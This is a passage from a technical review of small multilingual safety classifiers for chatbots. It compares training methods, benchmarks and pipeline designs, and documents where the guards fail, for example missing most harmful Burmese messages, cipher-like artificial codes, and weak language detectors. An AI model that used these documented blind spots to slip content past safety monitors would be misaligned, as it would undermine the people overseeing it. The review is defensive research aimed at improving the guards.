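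The two CREST guards scored best on mixed messages even though they are small. DuoGuard is about as large as the bigger CREST guard but did far worse. If Bansal and Mishra counted every request as harmful, the smaller CREST guard caught about 87% of the requests and DuoGuard about 36%.

CSRT contains only attacks, so a guard could score well by flagging any unusual mixture of languages. The CSRT paper reports this problem in a simpler kind of filter, which blocks text that a language model predicts poorly. The filter blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali requests and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones. People who mix languages every day would find it unusable. Few of them combine many languages in one sentence, so a realistic test would use mixtures common in a particular place, such as Hindi with English.

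### What a fair test would include

A fair test needs parallel items, which have the same meaning in every language. Without them, the items may be easier in one language than in another. In a shared hate-speech task that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo items were easier, and annotators agreed on them more often. Some items should be translated from English and others from languages such as Bodo or Swahili, so that English is not always the original.

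The test also needs items with no counterpart in other languages. Native speakers should write these using local slang, spelling, dialect and language mixing, and choose harms that matter where they live. These items can't measure the gap from English precisely, but they show whether a guard meets a minimum standard on realistic messages.

A fair test should pair every harmful item with a similar but harmless one on the same subject to check for false alarms, as in the local-topics part of SEA-SafeguardBench. For example, a question about how to poison a neighbour's dog could be paired with one about what to do if a dog has eaten poison. Seven of the 27 safety tests in the review have no analysis of false alarms, and only five measure them systematically.

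At least three native speakers should label each item without seeing the English label. One group should judge the originals and another the translations, which would avoid the weakness in the PolyGuard check. Developers should report items the labelers disagree on separately, since a guard's classification of them isn't clearly right or wrong.

The results should give recall and the false positive rate for each language, with 95% intervals. With 400 harmful items, a recall of 90% has an interval of about three points either way, and a recall of 70% about four and a half. The gap between two languages is less certain than either score. If recall is 90% in English and 84% in Swahili, with 400 items in each, the interval for the gap runs from about one to eleven points (parallel items may narrow this range). Confirming a false positive rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 harmless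 items.

Developers should publish the worst language's result alongside the average, because an average can hide a guard's complete failure in one language. But in a small test, the worst result is partly due to chance. If a guard had a true error rate of 30% in each of ten languages, a test with 39 items per language would typically show an error rate of about 41% for the worst-scoring language. With 400 items per language, it would show about 33% or 34%. A language that comes last in a small test should be tested again before anyone concludes that the guard works worst in that language.

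Developers should run the same test items on every size of classifier they release, including compressed versions, at the threshold they recommend to customers. Compression can affect languages unequally, so testing the full version is no substitute for testing the one that runs on a phone. Developers should also keep some items private, because a classifier trained on the published ones may score well without having learned the language.

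A large developer could afford such a test. Testing ten languages with 400 harmful and 400 harmless items each would take 8,000 items, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* already has 21,640 prompts and answers. Finding annotators may be harder. Tasawong and colleagues left out Lao and Khmer because they found no annotators who met their requirements, including good English.

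## Which training data and methods narrow the gap?

Training small safety classifiers on safety examples in many languages narrows the gap more reliably than any other method researchers have tried, usually with little loss of performance in English. The gain depends on how well the base model already handles a language, so speakers of the worst-served languages may benefit very little. Examples that reflect local customs and subjects also help, but the evidence for this comes from classifiers with at least 4 billion parameters.

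### Translating the training data

Labelled safety examples are scarce outside English, so most developers translate English ones. For PolyGuard, Kumar and colleagues used two open translation models to translate WildGuardMix, an English collection of requests and answers, into 16 other languages. Each translation kept the label of the English original. This gave 1.47 million examples. They added 430,000 from public records of real chatbot conversations, which GPT-4o labelled, for a total of 1.91 million.

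Comparing PolyGuard 7B with WildGuard 7B gives a rough idea of how much translated training data helps, because WildGuard was trained on the English original. On the 30 less-covered languages of RTP-LX, PolyGuard scored about twice as high as WildGuard, and in English it scored less than three points lower. The two guards have different base models, so translation may not account for all of the improvement.

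English scores fell more when the guards judged answers. Across seven English tests of answers in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard averaged 79.9 and PolyGuard 74.0. The biggest drop, from 94.7 for WildGuard to 63.4 for PolyGuard, came on XSTest, which is built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. The drop may come from relabelling rather than translation, because Kumar and colleagues also relabelled the data, and the model that settled disagreements leaned towards "harmful".

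They then trained each guard on translated examples alone, on real conversations alone, and on both.

| Training data | 0.5B, multilingual set (F1) | 7B, multilingual set (F1) | 0.5B, harmful posts (recall) | 7B, harmful posts (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 69.99 | 74.56 | 74.84 | 79.79 |
| Real conversations | 65.08 | 74.63 | 72.21 | 82.26 |
| Both | 70.35 | 74.88 | 78.82 | 81.27 |

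The 7B guard did as well when trained on real conversations as when trained on translations, although there were less than a third as many conversations. The 0.5B guard scored about five points lower on the multilingual set when trained on the conversations. A small model may need more examples, or it may need the even coverage of translated data, in which every language gets the same requests.

Adding real conversations to the translations raised the small guard's score on the multilingual set by only 0.36 points. English counts for half of that score. A gain this small could come entirely from English, so the experiment does not show whether real conversations narrow the gap.

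Removing bad translations did not reliably help either. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate GPT-4o's ratings of translations, used it to filter the data, and retrained their two larger guards. The Qwen2.5 7B guard got worse on most tests, while the Ministral 8B guard improved. The researchers suggest that clumsy translations resemble the messy text in toxicity tests. The filter also missed 27% of the translations that GPT-4o had rated bad, and 30% of those it marked as bad had a better rating from GPT-4o. They did not try the filter on the 0.5B guard.

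### More languages or more examples?

DuoGuard is useful to compare with the small PolyGuard because both have half a billion parameters and use versions of the same base model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that they began training DuoGuard with 2.06 million examples, 81% of them in English and the rest in French, Spanish and German. (This is not the team that compiled MultiJail, whose first author is also called Deng.) PolyGuard's training data had slightly fewer examples but covered 17 languages. Kumar and colleagues tested both guards.

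| F1 | DuoGuard 0.5B, English | DuoGuard 0.5B, others | PolyGuard 0.5B, English | PolyGuard 0.5B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.8 | 50.5 | 92.3 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.9 | 49.4 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| MultiJail | 89.2 | 41.8 | 94.4 | 73.6 |
| XSafety | 61.2 | 26.0 | 70.3 | 33.2 |

On RTP-LX, PolyGuard and DuoGuard perform equally well in English, but PolyGuard's gap between English and other languages is half the size of DuoGuard's. Outside English, PolyGuard scores higher on all four tests, by 7 to 32 points. The most likely reason is that PolyGuard was trained on more languages, since DuoGuard had at least as much training data, although the guards also differ in their labels and training methods.

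These averages are weak evidence about the worst-served languages. PolyGuard's training left out all three of MultiJail's low-resource languages, as well as Burmese, in which the small guard missed most harmful messages.

In a smaller DuoGuard experiment, Deng and colleagues trained the classifier first on English alone, then on English and French. Adding French raised its F1 on translations of the OpenAI Moderation test from 51.3 to 65.2 in French. F1 also rose by 7.4 points in Spanish and 12.9 in German, although the training data contained neither language. When they added Spanish and German examples, scores in those languages rose further, but English and French scores fell slightly because those languages now made up less of the data. All four languages are European, use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of online text, so the gains may not carry over to Tamil or Amharic.

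The Qwen team spread its data much less evenly across languages than PolyGuard's developers did. Chinese and English make up over 48% of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples. All languages outside the 13 largest together make up 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples. The team used its own model to translate the original examples into 15 more languages, but the guard officially supports 119. Support for most of those languages therefore seems to depend on what the base model learned in pretraining.

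On the less-covered languages of RTP-LX, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard model beat much larger guards trained mainly on English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes this to the multilingual base model. But the team did not publish a version trained on a more even mix of languages, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point gap at that size comes from the mix.

The share of harmless examples in the training data also affects how strict a guard is. The Qwen team found that doubling this share made its guard more permissive, and it passed borderline items it had previously flagged. If the share differs between languages, a guard can learn to be strict in one and lax in another, much as Astroware's guard learned to treat Chinese script itself as a sign of harm. Translating the whole dataset avoids this because every language then has the same share of harmless examples.

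### Choosing languages that help their neighbours

Translating examples into a hundred languages is expensive, and the translations are worst where speakers most need protection. For CREST, Bansal and Mishra tried to get most of the benefit from 13 languages. They chose them in five steps:

1. They translated MultiJail's requests into each of the 100 languages that the encoder XLM-R covers.
2. They ran every sentence through XLM-R, before any safety training, and averaged the lists of numbers it produced for the tokens. Each sentence then had one list.
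3. They averaged those lists over all the sentences in a language, so that each language had a single position in the encoder's space.
4. They sorted the 100 positions into eight clusters with k-means, a method that groups nearby points.
5. They picked one to three well-resourced languages from each cluster, translated their 30,000 English training examples into them, and trained the whole model on the result.

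Spanish represents the cluster that includes Galician, Hindi and Tamil represent 16 mostly Indic languages, and Swahili represents a group that includes Hausa, Xhosa and Amharic. Some clusters look odd. Malay is grouped with Chinese and Vietnamese, and Indonesian with Filipino, although Malay and Indonesian speakers can understand each other. The languages' positions may partly reflect how much text in each language XLM-R was trained on, or which translation system was used.

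Bansal and Mishra tested the idea on the Indic cluster by training separate models on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and running each on 15 languages. The Hindi model averaged 85.62, the Kannada model 84.84 and the Sindhi model 78.03. The Sindhi model scored 85.59 in Sindhi itself, so its lower average came from weaker transfer to the other languages.

For the low-resource languages Sindhi and Assamese, training on the language itself was little better than training on Hindi, at least when the Sindhi and Assamese examples were translations. The Hindi model scored 86.11 in Sindhi, about the same as the model trained on Sindhi. In Assamese, it scored 83.91, compared with 84.65 for a model trained on Assamese. A developer who can't get good Assamese data may therefore lose little by using Hindi.

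Transfer between clusters was weaker, and the published averages probably overstate the benefits. Four of Bansal and Mishra's six tests contain only harmful items. The table separates those four from the two that also contain harmless items.

| Average F1 by training language | Indic languages, harmful-only tests | Indic languages, mixed tests | East and Southeast Asian languages, harmful-only tests | East and Southeast Asian languages, mixed tests |
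|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Hindi | 91.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| Hindi and Chinese | 93.8 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 77.0 |

For Indic languages, training on Hindi beats training on Chinese by nearly five points on the harmful-only tests and about one point on the mixed ones. Training on both languages gives the best average over all six tests, and the paper presents this as complementary learning. But on the mixed tests, the combined model scores below the best single-language model in both clusters. A model that flagged more of everything would produce the same pattern. The paper compares Hindi with Sindhi only by averages over all six tests, so over-flagging could explain some of that difference too.

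All of these tests were machine-translated, and Sarvam-Translate translated every Indic language in both the training and test data, so the guard may have learned patterns specific to its translations along with the languages. The researchers also dropped any item over XLM-R's 512-token limit, which removed more items in languages whose words split into many tokens. Users who write long messages in those languages would reach the limit sooner.

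CREST seems to lose little performance in English. On the six English tests, the larger CREST averaged 86.3, and WalledGuard-C, an English-only guard of about the same size, averaged 86.9. But the paper does not compare CREST with versions trained only on English or on 13 randomly chosen languages. CREST's small gaps between languages could come mainly from XLM-R's pretraining in 100 languages, with the clustering adding little.

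### Training against a machine that writes hard examples

Deng and colleagues used a second model, the generator, to write new training examples for the DuoGuard classifier. The generator is an 8-billion-parameter chat model without safety training, so it does not refuse to write harmful requests. In each round, it writes eight new versions of an existing example in a chosen language, with instructions to keep them harmful or harmless like the original. The classifier then labels them. The researchers add the versions it mislabels to its training data, and train the generator to write more like those and less like the ones the classifier labeled correctly. Then they retrain the classifier from scratch and repeat.

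The two models are playing a game with this objective:

min over θ, max over φ: E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β × D(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

Here x̃ is a generated text, y is its correct label, and θ and φ are the parameters of the classifier and the generator. The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so the generator is trained to raise this term and the classifier to lower it. D measures how far the generator has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the game settles at a point where neither side can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that each side can adopt any probability distribution, which a real half-billion-parameter classifier cannot do.

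The method adds the most data where the classifier is weakest. English made up 81% of the starting data, but the examples from the first round were 35% German, 27% French, 24% Spanish and 13% English. After two rounds, the other three languages had nearly caught up with English. The final classifier averaged 74.9 in English across six tests and between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other languages.

These results do not carry over to languages outside those four, as the 41-point gap on RTP-LX shows. Extending the method to them would require a generator that writes them well. If it writes poor Burmese, a request meant to be harmful may come out as nonsense. Passing that request would then count as a classifier error, and the nonsense would enter the training data labeled as harmful.

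### Writing examples for local conditions

Training examples translated from English keep their labels, but they also keep the subjects of English-speaking countries. For SEA-Guard, Tasawong and colleagues had language models write new examples about Southeast Asia instead.

Each example started from a specified country, topic (one of 53, such as food or festivals), type of request, and intended category (safe, sensitive or harmful). One model turned these into detailed guidelines. A 27-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages then wrote the request in English and in a local language, in the character of someone of a given age and sex from that country. Four models, including the 27-billion-parameter one, wrote answers.

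A model rated the harm of each item ten times, choosing 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 each time. Items with an average rating below 0.33 were labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and the rest sensitive. For example, four ratings of 0.5 and six of 0.75 would average 0.65, so the item would be labelled sensitive. This method is far too slow for a live guard, but it gives more cautious labels than a single run.

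The researchers discarded items that didn't match their specification. They also removed items that a crude classifier could label from individual words alone, because a guard might learn to rely on the same shortcuts. About 870,000 examples per language remained.

Thirty-two native speakers each checked 100 examples and together rated 8% as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, the language in which small guards had failed most badly. When writing Burmese, the generator sometimes switched to Thai or English. Four of the 32 checkers were Burmese, so at least about a third of the Burmese examples they saw must have been poor.

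The trained guards still did well. The table compares the smallest SEA-Guard with the Qwen3Guard of the same size by area under the precision–recall curve.

| Area under the curve | Qwen3Guard 4B, English | Qwen3Guard 4B, Southeast Asian | SEA-Guard 4B, English | SEA-Guard 4B, Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, general topics | 94.1 | 90.0 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
| Messages, local topics | 98.4 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
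| Messages, cultural taboos | 56.8 | 49.0 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| Answers, general topics | 91.8 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 87.2 |

SEA-Guard narrowed the gap on messages and also improved results in English. The largest gain was on cultural taboos in local languages, although the same researchers built both the guard and the test, and used the same three labels in the test and training data. On answers to general questions, SEA-Guard was worse in both English and the local languages. Adding general safety data improved general results but weakened the guard on cultural subjects.

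Performance did not rise steadily between 200,000 and 600,000 training examples per language, and the clear gains came at a million. Tasawong and colleagues also compared their three final base models with several others on 100,000 examples, and only those three did well. Two of the three had extra training for Southeast Asian languages, so we can't attribute the results to the data alone. They did not train a guard with half a billion parameters.

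*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) adapted existing English examples. One language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them in English for the target culture, changing names, festivals, food and places. Google Translate then translated all the examples into eight languages. The researchers translated each one back into English and kept it only if a guard gave it the same label as the original. The dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English.

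With cultural adaptation, Joshi and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter guard averaged 82.78 over eight sets of multilingual tests, compared with 81.69 without it. The gain was 4.0 points on PolyGuard's translated messages but only 0.7 on messages from the researchers' own culturally adapted test. If local knowledge were the main benefit, the larger gain would more likely be on the adapted test. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting was sometimes superficial and left some examples unchanged.

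They also report that training on four or more languages helps the guard in languages it was not trained on. Those unseen languages included Italian, Korean, Finnish and Hebrew, and none were low-resource. The same guard's F1 was about 20 points lower in UbuntuGuard's ten African languages than in English.

*IndicGuard* uses a similar method for ten Indic languages, with about 25,000 training examples in each. Its 4-billion-parameter guard had an average gap of about one point between English and the ten Indic languages. The cultural examples came from the Hindi part of the CultureGuard data, and Google Translate translated them into the other nine languages. This means that a model adapted the Tamil examples for India in general, and software then translated them twice. The paper also reports that the guard generalises to six low-resource languages it was not trained on, including Dogri,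 Konkani and Sanskrit.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could help with low-resource languages if the larger model understands them better. Few people are available to label training data in these languages, so the larger model's judgements would serve as labels instead.

The Qwen team used a 32-billion-parameter model to correct its training labels. It split the data in two, trained on one half and relabelled the other, then swapped the halves. In English tests of the 4B guard, the corrected labels raised average F1 in strict mode by 0.5 points for both messages and answers. In loose mode, they raised it by 1.1 points for messages and 0.8 points for answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not measure the effect in other languages or on the 0.6B guard.

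The small YuFeng-XGuard was also trained by distillation, and its gap on RTP-LX messages was still nearly twice that of the 8B version. Its developers did not publish results for the small model without distillation, so the method may have narrowed the gap or made no difference.

### One small classifier for each language

A classifier for a single language avoids competition between languages. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with HerBERT, a Polish encoder with about 124 million parameters. They first trained it on 6,487 Polish examples that annotators had checked, then added about 8,000 translated examples from WildGuardMix, and finally added the 135,497 Polish examples in PolyGuard's data.

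They used three tests: 900 of their own hand-checked items, the same items with typing errors and other distortions, and a Polish translation of WildGuard's test. The scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe items.

| Macro F1 | Own test | Own test with errors | Translated WildGuard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, hand-checked examples only | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.678 |
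| HerBERT, plus WildGuardMix | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| HerBERT, plus WildGuardMix and PolyGuard | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.828 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, same full training | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.836 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | 0.784 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.924 | 0.882 | – |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 0.745 | 0.665 | – |

The Polish classifier matched the best multilingual guards on clean text to within a point, a difference that means little with 900 items. It beat them on text with errors, which is closer to how people type. It led PolyGuard 0.5B by 18 points on clean text, although that model is about four times as large and had Polish in its training data.

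HerBERT had an advantage, though, because the same team wrote its training examples and the test under the same rules. When trained only on the hand-checked examples, it scored 0.678 on the translated WildGuard test, well below Llama Guard as released. It needed the translated data to catch up. Adding more translations also made it less robust to typing errors, so a developer has to decide whether messages like WildGuard's or messages with typos matter more.

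After the full training, HerBERT's score fell sharply to 0.638 on an English translation of the team's own test, compared with 0.832 for Llama Guard with the same training. This weakness in English hardly matters on the phone of someone who writes only Polish, but a service with users in many languages would need a separate classifier for each language.

Krasnodębska and colleagues call Polish a medium-resource language, and their method used resources many languages lack. Polish already had its own encoder, a good translation model, over 100,000 translated safety examples and trained annotators. Ewe or Nyanja speakers can't count on any of these. Where an encoder such as XLM-R already covers a language, training on a related language may take fewer resources, and Sindhi and Assamese gained almost nothing from having their own models.

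### Which practices have the best evidence?

The ranking below is for small guards in low-resource languages. A practice ranks higher if researchers tested it on a small model, in such languages, and against a suitable comparison.

1. Training on well-resourced relatives of the target language, with a base model that already covers both. CREST is small, and Bansal and Mishra report separate scores for low-resource languages. The main doubts are the machine-translated tests and the possibility of over-flagging.
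2. Translating safety examples into more languages. The comparison of PolyGuard with DuoGuard is good evidence that this helps a half-billion-parameter guard on average, but the failure in Burmese shows that languages outside the training data can be left behind.
3. Writing examples for local conditions. SEA-Guard did well in languages as poorly served as Burmese, but with at least eight times as many parameters as the small guards that failed there.
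4. Training one classifier per language. The Polish results are strong for such a small model, but they come from a language with far more resources.
5. Generating hard examples with an opposing model. This nearly closed the gap among four European languages and left a large one elsewhere.
6. Distilling from a larger guard. The measured gains are about a point or less, in English, on a 4-billion-parameter model.

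Filtering out poor translations doesn't earn a place on the list, since it helped one guard and harmed another.

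## Can the system around a small classifier make up for its weakness?

An operator can recover some of the protection that a small classifier fails to give by translating messages into English before classifying them, reusing the chat model's own processing of each message, or sending some messages to a larger guard. But all three designs rely on another model that understands the language, and such models are often weak in the same languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language needs almost no extra computing power, but it requires labelled messages in every language and can't make the classifier better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones.

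### Translating the message first

A translate-then-classify system translates each message into English and runs an English classifier on the result. The classifier no longer has to process Burmese or Hausa, but the system still needs a translator that can.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, describe a system of this kind for 132 languages. It has three steps:

1. A detector identifies the language of the text. English text skips the next step.
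2. A translation model puts the text into English. The model is mBART-50, which could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan trained it further on Google's translations to cover the rest.
3. A 3-billion-parameter model writes a few sentences about whether the English text is harmful, then gives its verdict.

The whole system has 3.7 billion parameters, so it is not small by the standard used here. Its developers tested it on 500 chatbot answers and their translations, and compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B in the languages that model officially supports.

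| Accuracy (%) | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2 | 92.4 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Burmese | 76.9 | – |
| Swahili | 72.4 | – |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Hausa | 57.9 | – |
| Bambara | 54.4 | – |
| Meitei | 53.8 | – |

X-Guard's accuracy averaged 70.4% across the languages other than English. It caught 96% of harmful answers in English and 65% in the other languages, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers in English and 23% in the others. In Bambara, a language of Mali, and Meitei, a language of north-eastern India, it did no better than a system that flags everything, which would be 54.6% accurate because 273 of the 500 answers are harmful.

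X-Guard's final model classifies only English text, so most of the loss must come from translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and they suspect that covering 132 languages with one translator diluted its capacity. If so, the design moved the problem from the classifier to the translator. A shortage of training text doesn't explain every weak result, since X-Guard did worse in French than in Burmese. Llama Guard, which classified the French text directly, did far better. An operator would therefore do better to translate only from languages in which translation works better than direct classification.

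These figures may also overstate how well X-Guard works, because its translator was trained on Google's translations and the test items were probably Google translations too. X-Guard would have more trouble with slang and dialect.

### How errors add up in a pipeline

Suppose that translation into English preserves the harm in 90% of harmful messages, and that the English classifier catches 92% of those. The system then catches at least 0.90 × 0.92, or 83%, of harmful messages. It may also catch some of the 10% whose harm was lost in translation, for instance because a garbled translation still contains an alarming word, so its recall could be anywhere from 83% to 93%.

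Whether 83% is good enough depends on how well the guard works without translation. The 1B Llama Guard caught roughly 10% of harmful Burmese messages, so even a poor translator would help there. A multilingual guard that caught 88% of harmful messages in Indonesian might do better without a translator.

X-Guard's figures suggest that 90% is an optimistic estimate of how often harm survives translation for many languages. If X-Guard caught 96% of the answers whose harm survived and none of the rest, then the harm survived in about 68% of all answers.

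### Does translation help with text that people wrote?

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested whether small encoders detect toxic text better when it is first translated into English. The test data were posts and comments that people had written and labelled in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier separated toxic from harmless text better than the best classifier that read the original text and had not been trained on similar data. Translation had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had more combinations to choose from. But when they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, it still did better with translation in 12 languages.

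When a classifier had been trained on similar text in the same language, translation worked better in only three of seven languages. A good classifier for the language is therefore usually the better choice, but few low-resource languages have one.

Translation helped most in languages with plenty of online text and good translation software. According to the study, translation could therefore widen the gap between languages even while it raises average performance.

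A chat model used as the translator can also refuse to translate toxic text. Extra training in translation removed these refusals in every case that human annotators checked, but it could also make detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

Translation can also reduce differences in confidence between languages. When Yao and colleagues first translated everyday requests into English, the gap in how often correctly classified requests cleared the 0.9 threshold shrank from about ten percentage points to about one. English still did better when they fitted thresholds to give the same error rate in every language. The result may not hold for harmful messages.

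### Reusing the chat model's internal representations

A chat model is usually much larger than the guard, and it has to process a message before it can answer. Each of its layers converts the message into lists of numbers, called internal representations. If a harmful request produces similar numbers in English and Swahili, a classifier trained to recognise the English numbers may recognise the Swahili ones too.

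Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for the layer where languages align best. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same sentences in 53 languages and 20 artificial codes, such as English with every letter shifted along the alphabet. At each layer, they averaged the numbers over all the tokens in a sentence and calculated a score:

U-Score = average similarity of an English sentence to its own translation − average similarity of an English sentence to translations of other sentences

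A high score means that sentences with the same meaning have similar representations across languages, while sentences with different meanings have less similar ones. If the second term weren't subtracted, a layer that gave every sentence nearly the same numbers would look perfectly aligned. For natural languages, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81.

Verma and colleagues then trained a small network with two hidden layers to classify the numbers from layer 57 as harmful or harmless. They used 2,800 English examples and translations into about half of the languages and codes, and left the chat model unchanged. On four toxicity tests, the network averaged 73.4% using layer 57 and 59.1% using the final layer.

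The OmniGuard paper reports an improvement of 11.57% over the strongest rival. That figure matches OmniGuard's average lead, in percentage points, over PolyGuard 7B across 13 tests. But Aegis-Defensive had a higher average than PolyGuard, and OmniGuard led it by only about five points. Results by type of language are more informative.

| Accuracy (%) | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Artificial codes |
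|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| Aegis-Defensive 7B | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |

OmniGuard was weakest on the codes, which matter for stopping deliberate attacks but not for most people writing in their own language. It led PolyGuard by about six points in low-resource languages, and its gap between high- and low-resource languages was under three points.

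Some of OmniGuard's lead may come from over-flagging. Nine of the 13 tests seem to contain only harmful items, since a classifier that flags almost nothing scored close to zero on them. On the four tests that also contain harmless items, PolyGuard beat OmniGuard by 1.5 to 3 points. OmniGuard probably catches more harmful items in low-resource languages but also raises more false alarms, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many.

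Its accuracy also tended to follow the chat model's ability in each language, which Verma and colleagues measured by asking the model whether sentences were positive or negative. If the chat model can't process a language, the network gets little useful information from it.

The method requires access to the chat model's internals. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can copy the numbers layer 57 produces, but customers of a closed model receive only the finished text, so only the model's owner could add such a classifier. Changing the chat model also means training a new classifier, because the numbers have different meanings in another model.

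### Sending some messages to a larger guard

An operator could use a small guard for English and a larger one for the languages that the small guard handles badly. Suppose that 5% of messages are in such languages, that the guards have 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and that cost rises in proportion to parameters. If s is the share of messages that go to the larger guard, the cost compared with using only the small one is:

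cost = (1 − s) + s × (8 ÷ 0.6)

If s is 5%, this routing takes 0.95 + 0.67, or about 1.6, times as much compute as using the small classifier alone. Sending everything to the larger guard would take about 13 times as much. With the two sizes of Qwen3Guard, the routing would cut the gap between English and the 30 less-covered languages of RTP-LX from 18 points to about six.

The cost is higher for a company whose users mostly write in those languages. If 80% of its messages were in Swahili, it would pay nearly 11 times as much. A global company can protect its Swahili speakers more cheaply than a Kenyan start-up can, because most of its other users don't need the larger guard.

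A larger guard may also perform poorly in the language. On RTP-LX, the large models that Du and colleagues tested were 37 points less accurate in Swahili than in English. The base model can also make a large difference. Across all their tasks in Tamil, eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The operator has to test the larger guard in each language before relying on it.

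### Deciding which messages to send

Routing by language depends on a language detector, and *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) points out that detectors are also weaker for low-resource languages. Suppose the larger guard catches 60% of harmful Burmese messages and the small one 10%, as the two sizes of Llama Guard roughly did. If the detector recognises only 80% of Burmese messages and the rest go to the small guard, overall recall falls from 60% to 50%. The detector is likely to make the most mistakes on very short messages and on languages typed in an unfamiliar script.

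Code-switched messages are hard to assign to a single route. X-Guard's detector checks for messages made up of separate questions in different languages, and the system translates each question separately. On 100 such messages in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them with a harmful question between two harmless ones, X-Guard classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Splitting a message like this wouldn't work when someone mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. A safer rule would send every message in mixed or unidentified languages to the larger guard, though this would raise running costs.

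The operator can also send the larger guard only the messages that the small one classifies with low confidence. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested this with a 147-million-parameter encoder and an 8-billion-parameter guard on PolyGuard's multilingual message test.

| Share of messages sent to the 8B guard | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 66.2 |
| 43% | 77.4 |
| 62% | 81.1 |
| All | 85.8 |

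Sending the same shares at random would give F1 scores of roughly 75 and 78, so the small model's uncertainty was only modestly useful for finding its mistakes. It may be less useful in low-resource languages. On safety tasks, Du and colleagues found that overconfidence was 11.6 points higher in Swahili than in English. If a small guard is confident that a harmful Swahili message is safe, it will never send the message to the larger guard. It would help to send all messages in poorly served languages to the larger guard and use the small guard's confidence to route the rest.

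Speakers whose languages are sent to the larger guard may also wait longer. On a powerful data-centre chip, Minko and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per request for the small encoder, 0.05 for the 8B YuFeng-XGuard and 0.74 for WildGuard 7B. Users wouldn't notice the extra time with YuFeng-XGuard, but WildGuard would delay each message by most of a second, or twice that if it also checked the answer. A message that passes through both guards takes the sum of their times. If 62% of messages went on to YuFeng-XGuard, the average would be about 0.05 seconds, no faster than using YuFeng-XGuard for everything, but the system would need about a third less computing.

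### A separate threshold for each language

The operator can also keep the small guard and change only the score at which it flags a message. One way to choose this threshold is to run the guard on 100 harmful messages in a language and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the guard flags every message at or above that score, a new harmful message from the same kind of traffic has about a 90% chance of being flagged. The operator then checks how many harmless messages would also be flagged, which could be half of them in a language the guard handles poorly.

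Vangala and Vangala tested a similar method on news articles in 16 African languages. Their small classifier, which runs on an ordinary processor, labels an article by topic only if exactly one topic's likelihood passes a threshold. It sends the rest to a person. They set the threshold so that the correct topic would pass it for 90% of articles. With one threshold for all languages, the correct topic passed for 90% of articles on average, but for only 77.5% in Somali and 83.7% in Tigrinya. With a separate threshold for each language, the figure was between 89% and 91% in every language.

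Somali speakers got the promised reliability only because the share of Somali articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 43%. In a similar test on the sentiment of tweets, about 85% of Amharic tweets went to a person. Oromo was missing from the training data, and with the shared threshold, the classifier labeled 9% of Oromo tweets on its own. It was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three options. A separate threshold sent 97% of Oromo tweets to a person. Separate thresholds can stop a classifier from acting on text in a language it can't classify reliably, but a person or another system then has to classify that text.

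The amount of labelled data needed seems manageable. Vangala and Vangala recommend 100 to 200 examples per language. Reliability typically varied between samples by about three points with 100 examples and about two with 200. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy among the answers their models accepted, and reached 93.7% with 50 examples per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. But the models then accepted only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) confirms that English examples are no substitute for examples from each language.

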